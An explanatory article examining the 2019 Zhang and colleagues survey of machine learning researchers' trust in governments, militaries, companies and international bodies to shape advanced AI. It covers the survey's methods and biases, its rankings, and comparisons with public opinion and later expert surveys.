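# Whom machine learning researchers trust to manage AI: the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues

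## What was the survey, and how did it measure trust?

The 2019 survey collected machine learning researchers' views on the ethics and governance of AI. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by hand. Governance here means the norms, policies and institutions that guide how people build and use AI. Six researchers ran the survey: Baobao Zhang of Cornell University, Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania, and Markus Anderljung, Noemi Dreksler and Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Their funders included the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and the Minerva Research Initiative, a US Defense Department programme that funds social science. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) presented the main results, including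 a ranking of 21 organisations and types of organisation by how much researchers trusted them to shape advanced AI in the public interest.

Zhang and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers' opinions matter for governance, although these researchers hold no public office, because people close to a technology can spot its risks early, work on technical remedies, and choose employers whose values they share. They also compare AI researchers with earlier "epistemic communities", a political science term for networks of recognised experts whose shared knowledge and norms influence policy. They cite two examples from work published in 1992. Emanuel Adler described how experts developed the idea of nuclear arms control and brought it into international politics, and Peter Haas described how experts contributed to the ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerator and aerosol chemicals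 that damage the ozone layer. Zhang and colleagues expect AI researchers to play a similar role. The survey can support only part of this forecast, because it can show whether researchers agree with one another but not whether governments listen to them.

Besides trust, respondents also gave their views on military uses of AI, AI safety and publishing. AI safety research aims to make systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, and 68% of the 284 respondents who answered a question about it wanted it prioritised more than it was. Of the 373 asked about "pre-publication review", 59% agreed that research institutions should practise it. The term meant a serious discussion of whether to hold back parts of work that might do harm, lasting at least an hour and with the senior authors present.

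### The sample

The team emailed 3,030 people who had had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. Most had a paper at the 2018 meetings. A smaller group had published there in 2015 and had already answered a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. The team copied that survey's sampling method. The questionnaire took a median of 17 minutes, and one respondent in ten won a $250 gift card by lottery. Of the people emailed, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire, and 434 of them answered the questions about trust.

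The reported response rate varies slightly with the counting method. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which used other questions from the same survey, divides the 524 responses by the 2,652 authors from 2018 alone, giving 20%, and lists a further 84 responses from the re-contacted group. The two accounts are not fully consistent, but in both, about four in five of the people invited did not answer. The forecasting paper also mentions a technical error that left some questions out of the survey for part of the sample. The team sent out a corrected version, which people completed in March 2020, so not all the answers date from the autumn of 2019.

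The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance on the Open Science Framework, a public archive. Pre-registration makes it harder to search the data afterwards and report whichever comparison looks striking.

### The trust question

Respondents had to suppose that certain organisations were "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI". They then said how much they trusted each one to do so "in the best interests of the public". They could answer "a great deal of trust" (3 points), "a fair amount" (2), "not too much" (1), "no trust at all" (0) or "I don't know". The trust rating of an actor (any organisation or type of organisation on the list) is the mean number of points it received.

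Studies of trust commonly distinguish at least between being able to do a job and meaning well. Zhang and colleagues explain in a footnote that they wanted to measure benevolence and integrity, and that the wording takes capability for granted, which it does through the word "suppose". A respondent could therefore give the United Nations a 3 while thinking it incapable of regulating AI. A high rating means that if the body had the power, the respondent would expect it to act decently. It doesn't show that the respondent wants the body to have that power, or thinks it could gain the power or use it competently. Respondents may not have kept capability and intentions separate, though. Someone who thinks an organisation is muddled may also give it a lower rating on a question about the public interest.

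The wording also left respondents to decide what counts as "advanced AI" and which public was meant. The second choice could make a difference to the scores of national actors, because a government might look after its own citizens at the expense of everyone else, and a respondent could reasonably score it high or low for that.

The actors also differed in kind. Ten were named companies, including Google, Facebook, OpenAI and the Chinese firms Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, which had records that respondents could hold against them. Others were broad types, such as "non-governmental scientific organizations", with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence as the example. One was a hypothetical intergovernmental AI research organisation "similar to CERN", the European particle physics laboratory. It had no record to hold against it, and some of the goodwill towards it may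 have come from respondents' opinion of CERN.

### Five actors per person

Each respondent rated five actors, picked at random from 21, since rating all of them would have been tedious. Because the selection was random, the people who rated Facebook should resemble, on average, the people who rated the European Union. A difference between the two trust ratings then reflects different opinions of the two actors rather than differences in who rated them.

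Although 434 people took part, most actors received only about 100 to 134 ratings each, which makes the estimates less precise. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be off because only a sample answered, is between 0.05 and 0.09 points for these actors. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side of the estimate, or about 0.15 points for a typical trust rating. Two actors' ratings generally need to differ by about 0.2 points for their order to mean much.

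Four of the items were only for people working in certain countries. According to the questionnaire, only people working outside the United States could be asked about the government and the military of "the country where they do research", so these two ratings pool opinions of many governments and armed forces. Only people working in the United States or China were asked about the US and Chinese militaries. The US military received just 60 ratings and the Chinese military 66. Nearly all of these came from people working in the United States (56 and 60), so the rating of the Chinese military is in effect the opinion of researchers based in America.

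### How "don't know" became a number

When respondents answered "don't know" or gave no answer about an actor, Zhang and colleagues replaced the response with what they call the weighted overall mean, rather than simply leaving it out. They based this approach on the procedures of Donald Green's research group at Columbia University. *Green Lab SOP*, by Coppock and Green, presents those procedures as defaults for decisions that an analysis plan has not settled. Filling gaps this way is reasonable for background variables in an experiment, since it keeps every participant in the calculation. It is less suitable for the ratings being reported, because it pulls every actor's rating towards the middle.

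An invented case makes the effect plain. Suppose that the people with an opinion of some actor give it a mean of 0.50, and that 20% of those asked answer "don't know". The mean of all the ratings in the survey, across all actors, is 1.17. The reported figure is then

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 1.17 = 0.63.

The actor looks somewhat better trusted than it is. The same rule would make a well-trusted actor look less trusted than it is. With the same share of "don't knows", a true mean of 2.30 would be reported as 2.07. If that share is equal for all actors, the gaps between scores shrink but the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when the shares differ. For example, a second actor with a true mean of 0.60 whom everyone felt able to rate would keep its score of 0.60 and rank below the first actor, even though respondents trusted it more. The rule would therefore raise the scores of little-known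 organisations at the bottom of the table and lower the scores of those at the top.

This all assumes that "overall mean" refers to the mean across all actors. That reading is more likely because the description says the mean was taken "unconditional on treatment conditions", and the randomly assigned actor is the closest thing to a treatment in this question. If the team instead used each actor's own mean, the trust ratings would not change. Either way, the confidence intervals would be too narrow, because the calculation treats people who gave no opinion as if they had given one.

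How much this matters depends on how many people chose "don't know" for each actor. The appendix lists a mean, a standard error and a count for every actor, but not those rates. It does give them for several other questions, where they lie between 3% and 6%. At 5%, the invented actor's 0.50 would become 0.53, a small difference. But those questions were about the respondents' own field. A researcher in Zurich might well have been less likely to have an opinion on Tencent, and the rate for an actor like that could be as high as 20%. Outsiders cannot check this in the raw data, because the team promised respondents privacy and has not released individual answers.

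### Who answered and who did not

About four in five of the people invited did not answer the survey, and they may have differed from those who did. To check for this response bias, Zhang and colleagues looked up public information on all the respondents and on a random sample of 446 nonrespondents.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Work in industry | 35% | 36% |
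| Currently enrolled in a PhD | 33% | 20% |
| Mean h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Work in Asia | 12% | 12% |
| Men | 91% | 89% |

(Some people work in both academia and industry. A researcher with an h-index of 14 has 14 papers that other papers have cited at least 14 times each.)

Respondents were thus more likely to be academics, and more junior, than the people who did not answer. Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues analysed the survey's questions on migration in *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), and note that surveys of AI specialists commonly lean towards academics. Zhang and colleagues saw no "concerning levels of response bias" overall, and their figures support this for the lean towards academics. Among the actors that any respondent could be shown, academics and industry researchers disagreed most about non-governmental scientific organisations, which academics rated 0.40 points higher. Reducing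 the weight of academics from 80% to 68% would lower the organisations' average trust rating by only about 0.05 points.

Public records don't show attitudes, though, so comparing h-indexes could not reveal whether people with stronger views were more likely to respond. A researcher who already cared about the politics of AI may have been more willing to spend 17 minutes on a questionnaire about it, and may also have had stronger views about militaries or Facebook.

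Other gaps come from the choice of conferences. Industry staff who work on products seldom publish at NeurIPS or ICML, and neither do many people whose AI work lies outside machine learning. Zhang and colleagues say the sample may also lean towards theory over applications. Judging by the non-respondents, the shortage of women reflects the field. It probably had little effect on the trust ratings, since men's ratings were only 0.12 points higher, with a standard error of 0.08, and that difference could easily be chance.

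The thin coverage of China is a bigger problem, because the survey asked about Chinese companies, the Chinese government and the Chinese military. Zwetsloot and colleagues counted 209 respondents living in the United States and 54 in the United Kingdom, but only 21 in China. They did not know the country of another 72. Reluctance to answer does not seem to be the reason, since people working in Asia made up the same share of respondents and non-respondents. They were scarce among the authors at these two conferences. About 60 respondents had taken their first degree in China, so most of the Chinese-educated researchers in the sample were living abroad.

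## Which organisations did the researchers trust most and least?

No company and no national government reached the top five places. The bottom six went to Facebook and to Chinese companies and state bodies.

| Actor | Trust rating (0–3) | Standard error | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 | 0.06 | 104 |
| Intergovernmental research organisation (like CERN) | 2.08 | 0.06 | 114 |
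| European Union | 1.98 | 0.06 | 114 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | 0.06 | 103 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 0.08 | 122 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | 0.08 | 113 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 0.07 | 118 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | 0.09 | 99 |
| Google | 1.35 | 0.07 | 131 |
| Government of the country where they do research | 1.33 | 0.08 | 100 |
| Apple | 1.05 | 0.07 | 117 |
| US government | 0.94 | 0.07 | 113 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 0.06 | 108 |
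| Military of the country where they do research | 0.83 | 0.08 | 106 |
| US military* | 0.73 | 0.10 | 56 |
| Tencent | 0.69 | 0.06 | 116 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.06 | 104 |
| Alibaba | 0.57 | 0.05 | 131 |
| Baidu | 0.50 | 0.05 | 134 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | 0.06 | 115 |
| Chinese military* | 0.30 | 0.08 | 60 |

(*Ratings from people working in the United States only. With the few ratings from people working in China added, the US military scores 0.68 and the Chinese military 0.38.)

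Only two actors scored above 2 ("a fair amount" of trust), and none came close to "a great deal". The ten companies averaged 0.98, just under "not too much". The Partnership on AI scored almost twice that, although its members include tech companies as well as academics and civil society groups. Zhang and colleagues point out that the scientific bodies that scored highest play a fairly small part in developing and managing AI.

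### Did the militaries come last?

Short accounts of the survey tend to single out militaries. *AI Engineers Weigh In on AI Ethics*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reported that researchers "distrust military forces". *Sentences to ponder* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, shared a similar summary by the journalist Matt Yglesias. Both are accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that militaries as a group came last, when only the Chinese military did. Respondents gave their own country's military 0.83 and the US military 0.73, both above Facebook, Alibaba and Baidu. *AI researchers won’t be playing ‘trust fall’ with Facebook. Or China*, an article from the trade news site Biometric Update, correctly noted that the only actors below Facebook were Chinese.

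There is fairly strong evidence that respondents trusted their own countries' militaries more than this group. In a regression comparing every actor with Alibaba, Zhang and colleagues estimated that trust in the respondents' own militaries was 0.27 points higher, with a standard error of 0.09. The difference remains statistically significant after the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison when there are many.

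The US military's position is less certain. Its raters worked in the United States, so its score should be compared with the scores they gave other actors. They gave Tencent 0.85, Alibaba 0.67, Facebook 0.56 and Baidu 0.50, with standard errors of about 0.1 each. The US military's 0.73 falls within this range, and the differences are too small to rank it reliably above or below any of the four. These researchers clearly trusted it more than the Chinese military, by 0.43 points, which is more than three times the standard error of that difference.

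Respondents also trusted their own country's government (1.33) more than its military (0.83), a gap far too large to be chance. They seem to have trusted a government more when they worked in its country. People working in the United States gave the US government 1.11, compared with about 0.78 from everyone else, calculated by removing the US-based ratings from the overall figure of 0.94.

It is unclear whose opinions the two "own country" ratings include. The questionnaire reserved both items for people working outside the United States, but the appendix reports 2,288 ratings in total, and 434 people giving five ratings each would have produced only 2,170. People working in the United States gave 55 ratings of the US government and 56 of the US military. If the analysis counted those 111 ratings twice, once under the American heading and once under "the country where they do research", that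 would explain nearly all of the surplus. In that case, people outside the United States rated their own governments at about 1.60 and their own militaries at about 0.94. Either way, respondents trusted their own governments more than their own militaries, since people working in the United States also rated their government higher (1.11 against 0.73).

### Which gaps are real?

The EU scored 1.98 and the UN 1.74, a difference of 0.24. Each rating has its own sampling error, and for two independent estimates the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares:

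√(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10.

The difference is therefore about 2.4 times its standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.44. If respondents in general trusted the two equally, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in 1% to 2% of samples. Zhang and colleagues report this probability, called the p-value, as 0.010. Their figure is slightly lower than this rough calculation gives, probably because they used unrounded numbers and accounted for some people rating both bodies.

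Researchers probably trusted the EU more than the UN, but a p-value of 0.010 is only decent evidence for a comparison picked out after seeing the results. The 21 actors make 210 possible pairs, and if all the actors were equally trusted, about two pairs would still show a p-value of 0.010 or less. It is also unclear what respondents were rating. Zhang and colleagues say in a footnote that they meant "European Union" to cover the EU's government, relevant institutions within its borders such as universities, or both. The questionnaire gave only the name, so some respondents may have pictured the European Commission writing regulations, and others a well-funded network of laboratories.

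The order of the four leading companies is uncertain. OpenAI (1.50) scored 0.15 points above Google (1.35), with a standard error of 0.11 for the difference. The confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.36, so Google may have been level with OpenAI or even slightly ahead. Microsoft (1.43) and DeepMind (1.37) lie between them, separated by even smaller gaps. These results are therefore too close to show that OpenAI was the most trusted AI company. Apple scored clearly lower than this group, 0.30 points below Google, which is about three standard errors. Facebook was just as clearly below the other American companies, scoring 0.30 points less than Amazon, the next lowest.

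Near the top, the scientific organisations, the CERN-like body and the EU scored too close together to rank. At the bottom, Facebook and Alibaba differ by about 0.02 points, so Biometric Update's statement that Alibaba ranked lower matches the table but may not hold for researchers in general.

### Where respondents took their first degree

The largest disagreements in the survey were between respondents who took their first degree in the United States and those who took it in China. Zhang and colleagues pooled the ratings of the three Chinese companies and, separately, those of the seven Western ones.

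| First degree | Chinese companies | Western companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.46 | 1.16 | 0.71 |
| China | 1.29 | 1.56 | 0.27 |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures.)

Respondents educated in China rated both Chinese and Western companies higher than US-educated respondents did, and both groups rated Western companies higher on average. Home loyalty alone would not produce that pattern, but it does seem to play a part, because the gap between the groups was 0.83 points for Chinese companies and only 0.40 for Western ones. The difference between the two gaps is nearly three times its standard error.

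The split over the Chinese state is wider. US-educated respondents gave the Chinese government 0.14, close to the lowest possible score, while those educated in China gave it 1.30. The two groups gave the Chinese military 0.27 and 1.01 respectively. They hardly differed over the US government (1.08 and 1.00), so the respondents educated in China did not simply give higher ratings to every organisation.

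Only 14 respondents educated in China rated the Chinese government, and only 16 rated its military. The companies received 440 ratings from 159 people, so the pooled comparison deserves more weight than any single firm's rating. Most of these respondents were living abroad, and people who left China may see its institutions differently from colleagues who stayed. Zhang and colleagues did not ask respondents to explain their ratings. Researchers educated in China may know the companies better, through internships or friends who work there, or some may have been wary of criticising the Chinese state in a questionnaire run from abroad.

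Chinese companies ranked low partly because of who publishes at NeurIPS and ICML. If the survey had included only respondents educated in the United States or China, and given the two groups equal weight, Chinese companies would have averaged about 0.87, level with Amazon's actual score. They would still have trailed the Western average of 1.36.

European respondents did not lift the EU to third place. Those with a first degree from Europe gave it an average of 1.96, almost exactly the overall mean, and leaving out their 28 ratings would change the EU's score by less than 0.01. Respondents with a first degree from Asia rated the EU highest, at 2.15, and those with one from North America rated it lowest, at 1.68.

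The EU's lead over the UN also varied by where respondents were educated. Those educated in Asia rated the EU 0.57 points higher on average, those educated in Europe rated it 0.15 points higher, and those educated in North America gave both bodies 1.68. Each average is based on 25 to 42 ratings, so the pattern could be partly chance, but it suggests that the overall lead comes largely from respondents educated in Asia.

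### Academics and industry staff

Researchers in academia and industry gave mostly similar trust ratings. Four of the 21 differences between their ratings exceed two standard errors, while chance alone would produce about one such difference.

| Actor | Academics | Industry staff | Gap | Standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific organisations | 2.17 | 1.77 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| OpenAI | 1.55 | 1.21 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
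| Apple | 1.18 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| US military | 0.54 | 1.00 | −0.46 | 0.21 |

(Some people belong to both groups, so the standard errors are approximate.)

Working for a company evidently did not make people trust companies in general, since industry staff rated Apple and Amazon lower than academics did. They also rated OpenAI lower, but only 19 of them rated it and the difference could be due to chance. Their score of 1.00 for the US military also comes from only 19 people, so it is a rough estimate.

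These gaps show how much the sample's tilt towards academia, an excess of 12 percentage points, matters for each actor. For OpenAI the correction is

0.12 × 0.34 = 0.04,

which would lower its rating from 1.50 to about 1.46. Industry staff rated Microsoft slightly higher than academics did, so the same correction would lift Microsoft from 1.43 to about 1.45, and OpenAI's already doubtful lead would all but vanish. The US military would gain about 0.06 points. None of this disturbs the broad order of the table.

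The calculation is valid only if the academics who answered think like the academics who did not, and the same is true of industry staff. If people with stronger feelings were more likely to answer, changing the proportion of academics would not correct for that. The same method cannot test the effect of the tilt towards junior researchers, because Zhang and colleagues did not break down the trust ratings by seniority.

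Differences in attitude between respondents and non-respondents could matter far more than the mix of workplaces, because 83% of the people invited did not answer. Suppose the non-respondents would have rated the US military half a point higher than the respondents did. The mean for everyone invited would then be about 0.42 points higher (0.83 × 0.5), roughly ten times OpenAI's correction. That would put the US military well above Facebook and the Chinese companies.

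The extremes of the ranking are much harder to overturn. The EU scored 1.40 points above Facebook. The gap would disappear across everyone invited only if the people who did not answer trusted Facebook more than the EU by about 0.3 points on average. That is hard to believe, because they work in the same field and publish at the same conferences as the people who did answer.

### How the rated companies have changed since 2019

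The company ratings record opinion in the autumn of 2019, and several of the companies have changed considerably since then, OpenAI most of all. When respondents rated it, OpenAI was a research laboratory with a public reputation for caution. It had begun as a nonprofit in 2015, and in March 2019, six months before the survey, it announced a move to a "capped-profit" structure, a hybrid of nonprofit and business. During the survey it was still releasing GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it feared malicious use.

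In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a duty to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business and held 26% of it at the time of the change, while Microsoft held roughly 27%. In June 2026 the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) gave its valuation as $852 billion.

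OpenAI's new legal form could justify either more or less trust, because the mission is now a formal duty of the business but many more investors have money at stake. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the structures of Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three end up settling conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. If that is right, the change of form matters less than the growth in the amount of money at stake. Either way, OpenAI's 2019 trust score of 1.50 is a poor guide to what researchers think of it now.

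DeepMind was a separate subsidiary of Alphabet when respondents rated it. In 2023 Alphabet merged it with Google Brain, Google's own AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, so two entries in the table, which had almost the same ratings, now largely describe one organisation. Allan Dafoe, one of the survey's six authors, had moved to DeepMind by the time Zhang and colleagues published a short version of the paper in 2022, well after they had collected the answers.

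The company Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021, two months after the full paper appeared, and "Facebook" is now only the name of its social network. The survey doesn't show to what extent respondents had the social network or the company's AI research in mind.

Anthropic is not on the list because former OpenAI employees did not found it until 2021. It is a public benefit corporation with a trust meant to protect its mission. According to the filing that Lévesque cites, it had $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

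## How do the answers compare with the US public's and with other surveys of AI experts?

Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults in 2018, about a year before the survey of researchers. The polling firm YouGov conducted the public survey and supplied weights to make the answers representative of American adults. Zhang and colleagues compare the two groups' answers on similar scales from 0 to 3. Since the public sample was American, the fairest comparison is with researchers who worked in the United States.

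| Actor | US public, 2018 | Respondents working in the US | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military | 1.56 | 0.73 | – |
| University researchers | 1.56 | – | – |
| Scientific organisations | 1.35 | 2.09 | 2.12 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.35 | 1.86 | 1.89 |
| Intergovernmental research organisation (like CERN) | 1.30 | 1.96 | 2.08 |
| Microsoft | 1.26 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Amazon | 1.22 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
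| Google | 1.20 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Apple | 1.19 | 1.18 | 1.05 |
| United Nations | 1.06 | 1.77 | 1.74 |
| US government | 1.05 | 1.11 | 0.94 |
| Facebook | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

(University researchers were not on the respondents' list.)

### The military and the United Nations

The US public gave its highest rating to the US military and university researchers, which tied. Machine learning researchers working in the United States rated the military less than half as high, but they rated the UN higher than the public did, at 1.77 compared with 1.06. The public rated the military half a point above the UN, while the machine learning researchers rated it a full point below. The differences between the two groups' ratings of the military and of the UN are each about seven times their standard errors, far too large to be chance.

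US-based respondents trusted the UN more than the public did, and they also rated the scientific organisations, the CERN-like body and the Partnership on AI between 0.5 and 0.75 points higher. The two groups gave the US government almost the same rating but disagreed about the US military, so the researchers were not simply more suspicious of the state in general.

The researchers' national backgrounds can't explain much of their difference from the public. Many AI researchers in the United States grew up elsewhere, which might have lowered their opinion of the American military or raised their opinion of the UN. But respondents with a first degree from the United States also differed from the public by more than 0.6 points on both. They gave the military an average of 0.92 and the UN 1.73, though from only 17 and 22 ratings.

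The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. Zhang and Dafoe asked the public how much confidence they had in an actor either to develop AI or to manage its development and use, in the public's best interests. They asked about the military only as a developer and about the UN only as a manager. Most actors rated in both roles scored 0.1 to 0.15 points higher for developing AI than for managing it. Correcting for a difference of that size would still leave both gaps above half a point.

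The researchers were asked to "suppose" that each actor was capable, a difference that is harder to correct for. The public was not, so doubts about the UN's effectiveness could have lowered the public's rating of the UN, and a reputation for competence could have raised its rating of the military.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the US public may have rated the military highly on AI because it thought well of the military in general. They cite a 2019 report by Lee Rainie and colleagues, in which 83% of US adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public's best interest. The treatment of "don't know" answers would have made both gaps look smaller than they were, so it doesn't explain them.

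The researchers and the US public mostly agreed about which problems needed attention. In both surveys, each group rated how important it was for tech companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully. Data privacy, surveillance and the safety of self-driving cars were in both groups' top five. Treaties against the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons (weapons that can target and fire on their own once a human activates them) scored 2.58 out of 3 with the public and 2.47 with the researchers.

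The one large disagreement was over reducing the risks of US-China competition in AI, which the public rated at 2.52 and the machine learning researchers at 1.77. Worry about China might have made the public more willing to trust the military with AI, but neither survey tested this. Zhang and colleagues note that the machine learning researchers may have taken the risks seriously but doubted that tech companies and governments could manage them.

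### Did the public trust tech companies more?

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison lists ratings for "tech companies" of 1.33 from the public and 0.98 from respondents, but the two numbers measure different things. The public rated tech companies as a general category. Respondents instead rated individual companies, and 0.98 is the mean of the 1,171 ratings they gave to ten named firms, three of them Chinese.

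The seven Western firms received 790 of those ratings and averaged about 1.18. The three Chinese firms received 381 and averaged 0.58. Together they give the published figure:

(790 × 1.18 + 381 × 0.58) / 1,171 = 0.98.

The public did not rate any Chinese firms. Leaving them out of the respondents' average shrinks the gap from 0.35 points to 0.15.

The remaining difference could come from comparing a category with named companies. The public rated "tech companies" higher than any of the five companies they rated by name, which were Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon. Respondents working in the United States rated the same five companies, and their ratings average 1.12, compared with 1.13 for the public.

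On this evidence, researchers trusted big American tech companies about as much as the public did, but distinguished more sharply between them. They rated Microsoft and Google higher than the public did, and Amazon and Facebook lower. Facebook came last among the American companies in both surveys. Zhang and Dafoe did not include OpenAI in the public's list of companies, but used it as their example of a non-profit. The public gave non-profits 1.44 for developing AI, close to the 1.50 that researchers gave OpenAI.

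Some of the public's figures don't add up. For actors that the public rated both as developers and as managers of AI, Zhang and colleagues say they averaged the two sets of answers. An average should lie between the numbers that go into it, but three of these lie below both:

| Company | Developing AI | Managing AI | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Apple | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
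| Amazon | 1.33 | 1.24 | 1.22 |

Recalculating the public's average for the five companies from their separate figures raises it from 1.13 to 1.20, which is still close to the researchers' 1.12, given the sampling error. The military and UN ratings each come from a single question, and the appendix gives the same figures for them throughout.

### Do other AI experts distrust the military?

The 2019 survey drew mainly on academics, so its low rating for the military might not hold among people who build AI products. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, surveyed AI professionals at US companies for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The title quotes two answers about reasons to accept or refuse work on a Department of Defense project. They found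 people through LinkedIn, emailed about 4,000 in the spring of 2020 and received 160 responses (4%).

About 75 people answered the questions on trust. They trusted their own employer and academia most to develop AI in the public interest, and they trusted the EU and intergovernmental organisations more than US tech companies, the US government and the US military. This resembles the 2019 ranking, although everyone in the sample worked in industry. Aiken and colleagues compared their results with surveys of the American public and found that the professionals trusted the military less to develop AI than the public did, so this gap between experts and the public appears even in a sample without academics.

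A percentage based on 75 people can easily be off by 11 points through chance, and a 4% response rate leaves a lot of room for response bias. To test one possible cause of bias, Aiken and colleagues sent some people an invitation that left out national defence and security. This made no discernible difference to the response rate, which is weak evidence that strong feelings about the military did not decide who replied.

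Despite low trust in the military to develop AI in the public interest, fewer than a quarter of the professionals who answered felt negative about working on AI projects funded by the Department of Defense, while 38% felt positive and nearly 40% were neutral. They were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones.

A much larger survey provides weaker evidence. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave to a team at University College London in June and July 2024. When the team asked how government funding for AI should change, researchers were much less enthusiastic about military AI than about healthcare and education. This fits with low trust in militaries, but a researcher might instead think that militaries are useful and already have enough money.

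### What a bigger sample does and does not fix

The University College London sample is about eight times as large as that of the 2019 survey. It is also more international, covering 92 countries, and only a quarter of the people who gave a country work in the United States. But it includes a smaller share of the people invited. The team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and the final analysis covers 4,260 of them, or 4.3%, while 14% of those invited to the 2019 survey answered its trust questions. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number who started the questionnaire. A large sample does not reduce response bias, and O’Donovan and colleagues accept that their sample probably has some self-selection.

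O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that several widely reported surveys of AI researchers were small or badly designed. They mainly criticize a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers to forecast AI's development, including the probability that it would lead to human extinction or something similarly severe. O'Donovan's team objects that asking such questions treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. In the team's own survey, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most.

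The objection to forecasting barely applies to the 2019 trust question, which asked respondents for their own attitudes. The complaint about hidden disagreement is more relevant. OpenAI's mean of 1.50 could come from mostly lukewarm respondents or from a split between admirers and sceptics, and it is hard to tell which from Zhang and colleagues' table of means and standard errors.

### Do people in industry trust companies more?

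In the 2019 survey, people working in industry did not trust companies more than academics did. Across all ratings of the seven Western firms, academics averaged about 1.22 and industry staff about 1.09, a small difference that could be due to chance.

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, got quite different results in 2024, when it surveyed 1,013 AI experts based in the United States as well as the general public. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

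Opinion may have changed between 2019 and 2024, but differences in the questions could also explain the contrast. Pew asked about US companies in general, which for many of the industry experts included their own employer. The 2019 survey asked about randomly chosen firms, so a Google engineer might have rated Amazon, Apple and Facebook but not Google. If industry staff trust their own employer more than other companies, that would raise trust in Pew's survey more than in the 2019 one. Aiken and colleagues' results support this explanation, since the professionals they surveyed trusted their own employer more than US tech companies as a group.

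Academics may also have become warier of industry's influence on their field. A majority of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought the technology industry played too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, and 77% of that sample worked in universities or research organisations. Zhang and Dafoe did not ask the public this question, and the researchers surveyed in 2019 were not asked it either, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

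In Pew's survey, 55% of all experts had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 59% of the public. For the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively, the figures were 53% of experts and 62% of the public. These differences are small compared with the 2019 gaps over the military and the UN, but Pew's confidence questions covered only the US government and US companies, and researchers and the public had already been close on those kinds of actor in 2019. Pew also asked about regulating "effectively", which involves competence, something the 2019 question left out.

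Neither Pew nor O'Donovan and colleagues report ratings for the 21 actors on the 2019 list. Their results can show whether experts still have doubts about governments and companies, but not whether experts would still rate the EU above the UN, or where they would now rank OpenAI.

### Low trust, high expectations

Few of the professionals surveyed by Aiken and colleagues trusted the US government to develop AI in the public interest. Yet when the team asked 62 of them who was responsible for mitigating AI's harms, nearly all named national governments. These answers are compatible, because someone can want a government to limit a technology's harms without wanting it to build the technology.

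Two thirds of the researchers in the University College London survey agreed that the creators of AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers questions over several rounds. Its 272 experts placed responsibility for AI's risks mainly on the leading developers and on the bodies that govern AI. According to the study, this arrangement works only if those actors have adequate incentives, and that is a lot to assume if about half of experts lack confidence in them.

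In Pew's 2024 survey of the American public, 70% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 54% of Democrats. The two parties were equally doubtful about companies. Pew collected these answers before the change of administration in January 2025, so the partisan gap may be different now.

A more recent poll, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, measured approval rather than trust. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 67% of US adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and that few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten wanted the US government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

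More than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Researchers could hold that view because they distrust the companies doing the work, or because they think the technology is too dangerous no matter who controls it.

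## What follows for the governance of AI?

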